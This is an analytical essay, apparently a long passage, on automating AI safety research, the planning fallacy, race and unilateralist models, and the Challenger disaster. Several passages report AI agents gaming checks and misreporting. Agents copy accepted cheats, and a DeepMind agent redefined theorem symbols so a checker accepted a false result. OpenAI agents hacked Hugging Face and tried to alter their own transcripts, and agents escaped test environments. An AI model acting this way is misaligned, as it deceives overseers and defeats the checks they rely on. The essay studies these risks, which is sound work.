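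Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Choosing the right model might prevent much of the problem, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one of 100 research agents at Google DeepMind discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a mathematical theorem, so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true while its text stayed the same. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the platform added it to a shared library where other agents looked for good techniques. Even computer-checked proofs therefore need a reliable check that they prove the right statement.

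Developers could stop agents from sharing their work, but sharing helps make them productive. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' forum in one trial, the agents closed 17% of the gap to a perfect safety score instead of 23%.

It is less clear whether bad habits pass to the next generation of models. In Vaid's tests, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so little of the effect survived. Vaid did not test what happens when a developer trains a new model on accepted work, the route that matters most for the plan.

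A simple calculation shows what such a test would need to measure. Let e be the chance that a handover introduces a serious fault into a sound generation, and c the chance that a handover removes a fault already there. After many handovers, the chance that the current generation is faulty settles at

e / (e + c)

If e is 5% and c is 20%, this comes to 20%. If later generations never remove faults, the chance reaches 40% after ten handovers and keeps rising. With a new model every nine days, ten handovers would take three months. Better researchers should be better at finding old faults, which would raise c. But a faulty generation would be judging itself and its successor, perhaps using measures of success that contain the same fault, which would lower c.

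### Whether the first system already needs the problem solved

Critics object that the plan to hand safety research over to AI systems is circular. Before people can hand it over, they have to be able to tell sound work from work that only looks sound, and to make sure that the first system's more powerful successors stay aligned. The critics consider these the hardest parts of alignment, so people who could do both would have little left to delegate. I. J. Good's hope that a machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it was circular in the same way.

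The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), replies that the first system only has to do alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts, which doesn't require superintelligence. He argues that aligning this system is no harder than aligning a superintelligent one without help, and may be easier. People also don't have to make the major discoveries in alignment before they build it, just as an engineer doesn't have to be a great physicist to build an AI system that does physics.

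Carlsmith would first use AI systems to do an enormous amount of research that experiments can check. Much of that work would go into better ways of judging research that experiments can't check. For example, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reach those results with the model's help. A method of supervision that passed many such tests would deserve more trust on questions with no known answer.

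AI systems can do the safety work in time only if people can evaluate the research, prevent scheming or get good work despite it, and provide enough time, computing power and staff. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at this but finds failure on any of the three conditions worryingly plausible. He also thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and expected the first automated researchers to resemble them if they arrived soon. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't clearly refute these views, but they did try to alter their own transcripts, and people need records they can trust to evaluate research.

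The critics are right that some trust has to come first, but how much is needed depends on how well people can check the work independently. A mathematician can use a proof from someone she doesn't trust, because she can check it herself, but she would need to trust a colleague a great deal to accept an unexplained assurance that a new model is safe. The circularity is therefore a serious problem for the later stages of the plan, in which agents write the assessments, and a much smaller one for the kind of work that Wen and Chen have automated.

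### Whether safety work can keep the same pace

Safety research could succeed and still come too late. In a reply to Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because companies can judge it by objective results such as revenue and try again after a failure. Alignment research, the reader argues, relies on fallible human judgment, and a failure may be final. Carlsmith partly anticipates this, arguing that AI systems that cheat or flatter when doing research would slow capabilities work too, so companies have a commercial reason to prevent such behavior. But a bug in a safety assessment could let a dangerous model through, whereas a bug in capabilities work usually wastes a training run.

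If AI can do a smaller share of safety research than of capabilities research, safety research would speed up less, even with the same resources. Suppose AI can do 90% of capabilities research and 50% of safety research, and does its part 100 times as fast as people. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research would become about nine times as fast and safety research about twice as fast. These shares are invented, but developers could measure the real ones.

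Long experiments could widen the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents trained a model for about 30 minutes per attempt, so they could try hundreds of ideas, but some faults may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. If software doubled every two weeks, a developer could run only four three-day tests in sequence between doublings. Chen and colleagues accordingly warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. More agents could run more tests at once, but they couldn't make a three-day test finish sooner.

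They would also need chips that the developer could use for something else. Agents cost about $4 an hour in Chen and colleagues' experiment, compared with $150 for a human researcher, but long tests on large models are expensive. If a developer gave safety a fixed share of its computing power, safety research would grow along with everything else, but the developer would be under constant pressure to cut that share because capabilities research brings in revenue sooner. A promise made in advance, such as OpenAI's to its Superalignment team in 2023, helps only if the company keeps it when chips are scarce. Carlsmith offers no way around this problem and says that people will have to make the investment and create the time. He considers it extremely dangerous to attempt the research frantically in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

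### What cannot wait for AI help

Even if the plan works, people can leave a problem to later AI systems only if trustworthy help arrives before the problem does and while a solution is still available. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some problems will arrive before that help does, and that solutions to others will no longer be available when it comes.

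Aligned AI may arrive too late to help against new weapons, because a model can help someone design a pathogen without being aligned. Rivals may also have to agree before an intelligence explosion to share power after it, while none of them knows who will be ahead, because the eventual leader would have much less reason to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people can reform slow institutions only if they begin before the explosion.

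Better preparation could also bring AI help sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose removing bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in government, and building and testing AI tools for decision-making before officials urgently need them. Early testing would give officials a record of when the tools were right, which they would lack if they first used them during a crisis.

The same two conditions apply to alignment research. People can leave many of the methods for aligning very advanced systems to later models, since those systems don't exist yet and better researchers may find better methods. But people have to take the first steps themselves. Before its agents start the research, a developer needs secure workspaces, scoring that agents can't game, and reviewers with enough time. It also has to assess the first generation of agents without relying on the agents' own reports.

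## How estimates of difficulty go wrong, and whose estimate decides

A developer that wants its safeguards ready before AI systems take over the research has to estimate how long the preparations will take. If these estimates usually turned out too short, that would directly support the claim that developers underestimate how hard control is. There seems to be no public record of these estimates, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of work and from forecasts of AI itself.

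### The planning fallacy

People tend to believe that their own project will go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 students in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis was actually submitted.

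| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. The worst-case row is the most useful for anyone planning a safeguard. About half the students missed even the date they had chosen by imagining a bad outcome, which is how a careful manager might set a schedule.

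In another of the studies, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about possible problems and 7% were about past experience. When students explained why an earlier project had been late, they tended to blame causes that would not apply next time. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction.

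The size of the error varied. The theses took 1.6 times as long as predicted, and ordinary tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs took about 1.8 times as long. In the think-aloud study, where students stated their deadline before predicting, tasks took only 1.2 times as long. If the same range applied to a safeguard that a developer expected to build in 18 months, it would take between 21 and 33 months.

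The range may not apply, because it comes from students rather than companies with project managers, although *Backward planning* notes that later studies found the same bias in work-related tasks. A thesis by Thomas found that people estimated a task's duration more accurately if they had done all or much of it before. A developer installing its tenth monitoring system probably knows how long that takes, but it has no such experience with a safeguard against an ability that no earlier model had, where a mistake would do the most harm.

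Deadlines also help. In one of the studies by Buehler and colleagues, 81% of the students with an outside deadline met it, though only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. But nobody can say in advance when a dangerous capability will arrive, so its arrival can't focus a team's efforts as a deadline does.

When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task, the observers guessed too late. Critics who expect a developer's safeguards to be late could therefore be too pessimistic, even if the developer is too optimistic.

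### How forecasters did on AI progress

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions.

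| What AI achieved | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were surprised four times in the same direction, which suggests that their low probabilities were mistaken and not just unlucky. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so this looks more like one large misjudgment than four. Across all subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

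The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. AI would be harder to control if dangers generally arrived sooner than forecast and remedies arrived later. Two climate technologies are too few to establish this pattern, and both depend on building industrial plants, whereas many AI safeguards are software.

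People can underestimate the speed of AI progress without underestimating the difficulty of control. Someone who expected AI to reach the Olympiad standard in 2035 may have thought controlling such a system would be nearly impossible, or trivial. An error about speed still makes plans worse if people have scheduled their safety work around the later date. The tournament's resolved questions covered AI benchmarks, energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, and none of those results shows whether the forecasters misjudged how hard AI is to control.

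A small survey shows how much AI forecasting experts and superforecasters can differ about the chance of faster AI progress. With the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight people with experience of AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

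METR then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement about speed disappeared, but the two groups still disagreed about consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving of world energy use in one year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

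The superforecasters attributed their low figures to physical barriers and human intervention. Human intervention is at least a large part of control, so they were in effect predicting that people would respond in time. If the experts are right, the superforecasters have badly underestimated the difficulty, but nobody can check either group's forecasts yet. The medians are also unreliable, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

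### Errors in the other direction

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger, as the full model was weak by present standards. Two computer science graduates had published their own model of about the same size in August, and no wave of misuse followed, which suggests that the delay was not what prevented harm. The mistake did little harm, since it only delayed a weak text generator by nine months, though false alarms can make people slower to believe the next warning.

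People have also overestimated how much AI speeds up their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced the time by 20%. It had actually increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, with machine learning experts predicting a 38% reduction and economists 39%.

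So programmers expected a job that would have taken 100 hours without AI to take 76 hours with it, and it took 119. Doing the work barely corrected their belief, which is more worrying than the wrong forecast. People may keep misjudging how much AI helps them as long as nobody times the same kind of work without it.

A developer that overrates the help it gets from AI will expect capabilities to grow faster than they do, so it may prepare for control problems too early. It will also expect AI to speed up safety research more than it does, so it may start that research too late. The second effect is more dangerous if the developer's whole plan depends on AI doing the safety work.

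The trial used the tools of early 2025, and its result is out of date. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the programmers most enthusiastic about AI refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

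As AI gets more useful, such trials get harder to run, so most of the remaining evidence is people's own impressions. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made them three times as fast, at the median, and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. The fourfold gain estimated by Anthropic's staff is also an impression. It may be about right, but neither the trial nor the survey can confirm it.

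### What insiders now expect

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the danger was real. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. This was a personal estimate, and Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the current risks low.

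Others in the field have given similar figures. Axios lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Paul Christiano, whose case for learning from early failures is among the best replies to MIRI, joined OpenAI's board that week. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

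People who talk like this probably don't think control will be easy. But their extinction estimates don't show how hard they think it is, because each estimate combines the chance that someone builds superintelligence in time, the chance that people then lose control of it, and the chance that this kills everyone. If one person puts these chances at 50%, 40% and 50%, and another puts them at 20%, 100% and 50%, both arrive at a 10% chance of extinction, even though the first thinks control is more likely than not to succeed and the second thinks it is hopeless. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence of how hard he thinks control is than his percentage.

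Some critics say Anthropic and OpenAI use warnings to exaggerate the power of their products, so as to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). The three reporters had spoken to dozens of employees over several months and found them increasingly frightened, which suggests that the fear is sincere but doesn't show that it is justified.

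Nathan Lambert makes a better objection in Interconnects. He accepts that Coxon and many others are sincere, but thinks life inside these companies, where people work with "a religious energy", distorts their sense of how the technology is advancing. He puts the chance of complete extinction so low that he sees no point in discussing it. He also argues that insiders overestimate how much AI will gain from improving itself because they underestimate human bottlenecks in building models. But he concedes that the same people have repeatedly been right about AI capabilities, and more often than he was.

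Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. A good record of forecasting AI capabilities therefore gives neither insiders nor sceptics much extra authority on extinction risk.

But Lambert thinks the companies do not watch their models closely enough, and points out that in some cases OpenAI did not know for weeks that its own agents had been hacking. So a person can dismiss the extinction figures and still think developers underestimate the work needed to control AI in the near term.

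### When the most optimistic developer goes first

If each leading developer acts on its own estimate of the difficulty, the one that expects the least trouble will be ready to go ahead first. The average estimate would therefore not determine what happens, even if it were right.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let n developers each estimate how much safety work a new kind of model needs. Each estimate equals the true amount plus a random error, and the errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve. Each developer goes ahead once it has done as much work as its own estimate requires. The deciding estimate is then the lowest of the n, and on average it falls below the truth by

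n · ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

standard deviations, with the integral taken over all values of x. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the share of the curve below x. The table adds an example in which the necessary work really takes 18 months and the errors have a standard deviation of six months.

| Developers | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate, in standard deviations | Time the first developer allows |
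|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 months |
| 2 | 0.56 | 14.6 months |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.0 months |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.8 months |

With five developers, the first to go ahead has done about 60% of the necessary work, even though no developer is biased. An outsider who surveyed all five would get an average close to 18 months and conclude that the industry understood the problem. Underestimation can therefore determine what happens even when it is uncommon among the people involved.

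Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, study a closely related problem. In their model, several agents can each take some step that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it does good overall. If a single agent's judgment has an error with a standard deviation of 1 and the step really has a value of −1, that agent will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With N agents judging independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

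1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the 16%. This comes to 58% for five agents and 82% for ten. The harm needs no selfishness, and only one of them has to be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and hadn't. GPT-2 fits the pattern as well, since OpenAI's decision to hold back the full model lasted only until somebody else disagreed, though in that case the disagreement did little harm.

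The curse also works in reverse when every agent has a veto, because the most pessimistic one then decides and good projects are blocked. Whether the result is too much risk or too much caution depends on whether a project needs one party's consent or everyone's. At present, a frontier developer generally does not need its rivals' consent to train a model.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people mistake the unilateralist's curse for a flaw in collective action that affects agents of any kind. A rational agent would notice that being the only one willing to act is itself a sign of error, and would demand stronger evidence. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point and calculate how much stronger the evidence should be. In one version of their model, where good and bad steps are equally common, agents should act only if a step appears to be worth at least 0.54 when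 there are two agents, and at least 1 when there are four. They doubt that people can do this reliably. A developer that finds itself ready before its rivals is more likely to take this as proof of its own skill than as a sign of error.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* challenges the remedy, a principle that agents should defer to the group. It notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, concede that the historical record does not support this principle. Many good things have happened because someone ignored a cautious majority. This is a serious objection to deference as a general rule, but it has less force for steps that might be irreversible, because the benefits of past boldness came when people could recover from the failures.

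The calculation also assumes that optimism alone decides who goes first, but money, chips and talent matter too, and a well-funded pessimist may be ready before a poorly funded optimist. If a developer's optimism has a correlation of only 0.3 with how soon it is ready, the average shortfall for five developers drops from 1.16 standard deviations to 0.35, or about two months in the example. The real correlation is unknown but probably positive, since a company that thinks a problem is easy spends less time on it. The 1.16 figure is the upper end of a range.

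### Shared information and shared mistakes

Developers do not form their estimates in isolation. If all five revealed their estimates and each adopted the average, the selection effect would vanish, because all five would be equally optimistic. The average would also be more accurate than a typical single estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1. Forecasting records support this gain in accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than individual forecasters.

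Pooling works much less well if the developers make the same mistakes. They read the same papers, use many of the same tests and hire one another's staff. Coxon, for example, had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. The table shows results for five developers that each act on their own estimate but whose errors are correlated.

| Correlation between any two developers' errors | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate | Chance that the lowest estimate is too low | Chance that all five are too low |
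|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Correlation between estimates weakens the selection effect, so the figures of 1.16 and 1.54 are too high for companies that share so much. But it also makes it more likely that all the companies are wrong in the same way, leaving no cautious rival to object. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging all five estimates reduces the standard deviation only to 0.77. The shared error could be too much worry as easily as too little. Only evidence that doesn't rely on the shared assumptions, such as a test built on different principles, would reduce it.

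### A race in which nobody is mistaken

Developers may also skimp on safety without misjudging anything. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper that models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Armstrong (2016) also wrote a *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, but the race model does without that paper's assumption that everyone acts for the common good. It assumes the following:

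- Each team has some level of capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1.
- Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for every team.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

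Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore holds back only if s is at most Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it can choose full safety.

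If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. When capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, that level is μ/(n · e) for n teams, again capped at 1. The next table sets μ at 4, so differences in capability can matter up to four times as much as giving up all safety work.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows all of them |
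|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% |
| 10 | 1 | 60% | 65% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information about where teams stand raises it too. A leader who can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety to cut, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell when cutting safety would win the race.

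The percentages are not forecasts, because the model allows only one race with one winner, requires every team to build, and treats safety only as a disadvantage, although a safer product can win customers. Agreements between developers could also change the pay-offs. Still, the model shows why careless conduct is weak evidence that developers misjudge the risk, since every team in it knows the odds precisely and some still accept a 60% chance of disaster. Anthropic uses the same kind of reasoning when it explains that it continues development because a pause might only help less cautious rivals.

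Learning that control is harder than they thought might not change the teams' choices either. Suppose they all believe a safety level of 0.8 gives an 80% chance of a safe outcome, but the true chance at every level is half what they think. Disaster is then much more likely than they expect. Discovering the error would halve the value of both winning and letting a rival win, so each team would choose the same safety level as before. Teams can therefore be in a race and also share an underestimate of the difficulty, and correcting the underestimate helps only if someone can also leave the race or slow it.

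Developers that use the same methods tend to have similar capabilities. This similarity weakens the selection effect, but it also makes the race more dangerous, because it shrinks the lead and leaves less room for safety.

The two models have opposite implications for openness, but they concern different kinds of information. Sharing evidence about how hard control is, such as which safeguards failed and how long repairs took, brings the most optimistic developer's estimate closer to the average, while sharing evidence about who is ahead can intensify the race. These kinds of evidence are difficult to separate, because a result such as METR's time horizon for a new AI model is evidence of both. Incident reports are easier to share safely, since a developer can describe how its agents got out of a test environment without revealing how capable its next model will be.

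## How organisations come to accept growing risk

An organisation can start with a strict safety standard and loosen it a little after every success, until it accepts a risk it would have refused at first. This can happen even if there is no race and nobody falls for the planning fallacy. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

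### The damaged seals

Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The second ring was there in case the first failed. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected the hot gas inside to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how they responded when they learned that it could.

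The first warning came in 1977, before any shuttle had flown. Thiokol pumped water into a booster case and found that the pressure opened the joint, when it should have closed it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause serious trouble, and the basic design stayed the same. In December 1982 NASA officially stopped counting the second O-ring as a reliable backup, but managers at Marshall and Thiokol went on treating it as one.

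| Flight | Damage to the seals | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion in flight, 0.053 inches deep | The reviews before the next flight did not consider it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a laboratory, so flights continued |
| January 1985 | Hot gas passed several first rings, and heat affected a second ring for the first time | Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
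| April 1985 | A first ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring eroded too, but held | Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches, and its booster manager waived it for six flights in a row |

The original standard allowed no damage, but by 1984 NASA accepted damage up to 0.090 inches deep, which left a margin of about 5% before the depth that the laboratory had tested. In April 1985, erosion on one flight reached nearly twice the supposed maximum. The booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained that the calculation behind that maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and this ring never had. NASA could therefore keep using the calculation after a flight had far exceeded the maximum.

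One safety check made the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Higher pressure made the check more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

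The warnings also got shorter as they went up the hierarchy. In February 1985 Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that identified cold weather as a factor. It reached the top-level review as a single page that did not mention temperature. That December, Thiokol's Brian Russell asked for the erosion problem to be marked as closed, although his colleagues were still looking for a solution. He told the Commission he did so because he had been asked to.

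### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest launch so far, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C) and had damaged a second ring. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to follow moving metal. In Thiokol's own bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

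According to testimony to the Commission, Thiokol's engineers recommended in that evening's telephone conference not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer arguing for it. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol recommended launching.

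Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. There is usually too little evidence about a rare failure to prove either side right, so the decision depends heavily on which side has to prove its case.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, and because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature seemed not to matter. Counting all flights, seals in the joints between segments were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

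### How little a safe return proves

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

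Some engineers were less worried. For the Shuttle's main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300 and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets, 121 had failed, which supported the higher estimates. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

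Challenger took off after 24 safe shuttle flights, which many people at NASA took as evidence that the shuttle was safe. If each flight has a probability p of disaster, the chance of n safe flights in a row is

(1 − p)^n

The chance of 24 safe shuttle flights in a row is 79% if the risk of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, and 99.98% if it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right, which is almost no help in choosing between estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights in a row to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 100. Shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two were lost, or about 1 in 68.

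The damaged seals were much better evidence of the risk than the safe landings. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The builders had designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack showed they had misunderstood something, and nobody could predict how deep the next one would be.

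### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like misconduct, with "amoral, calculating managers" who broke the rules to keep to a schedule. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind in the National Archives, where the documents showed people consistently following NASA's procedures. She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance. People see something that departs from the design, find a reason to accept it and get a good result. They then compare the next departure with the last one they accepted instead of with the design.

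Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why this seemed reasonable at the time. A damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The cold launch of January 1985 looked like a one-time event. Later, damage became so common that it seemed to confirm that the boosters were working as predicted. NASA also needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress. It stopped flights for plainly deadly faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers couldn't correct the project teams' error because they relied on those teams' analysis.

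Vaughan and the Commission disagree about who at NASA knew of the seal problem. Vaughan writes that everyone did, whereas John Young, the chief astronaut, called it "the secret seal". Both accounts are probably partly right. NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the erosion in August 1985, but the officials in charge of the launch did not know about the six waivers. People who testify after a disaster also have good reason to remember knowing less than they did.

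The disagreement matters because it affects the remedy. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, improved its records and promised to put safety before schedule. In 2003, after 87 more safe flights, it lost the shuttle Columbia because insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck a wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found "a pattern of acceptance" without sufficient engineering justification. If a few bad managers had been the main cause, replacing them should have helped more. Vaughan points out that NASA never made its safety offices properly independent, as the Commission had recommended, and that later budget cuts undid other improvements.

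### Unavoidable accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems even a well-run organisation could not prevent accidents. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators can't recognise in time. He calls it tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in. In a system that is both, small failures will eventually combine and spread before people understand them.

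Perrow argued that backups and alarms don't solve this, because they add parts that can interact. He also saw a conflict in how to manage such a system, because its complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while its tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. Challenger was not a normal accident by Perrow's definition, since a single part failed in a way that engineers had warned about. He thought Vaughan's account gave too much weight to culture and too little to the power managers held over engineers.

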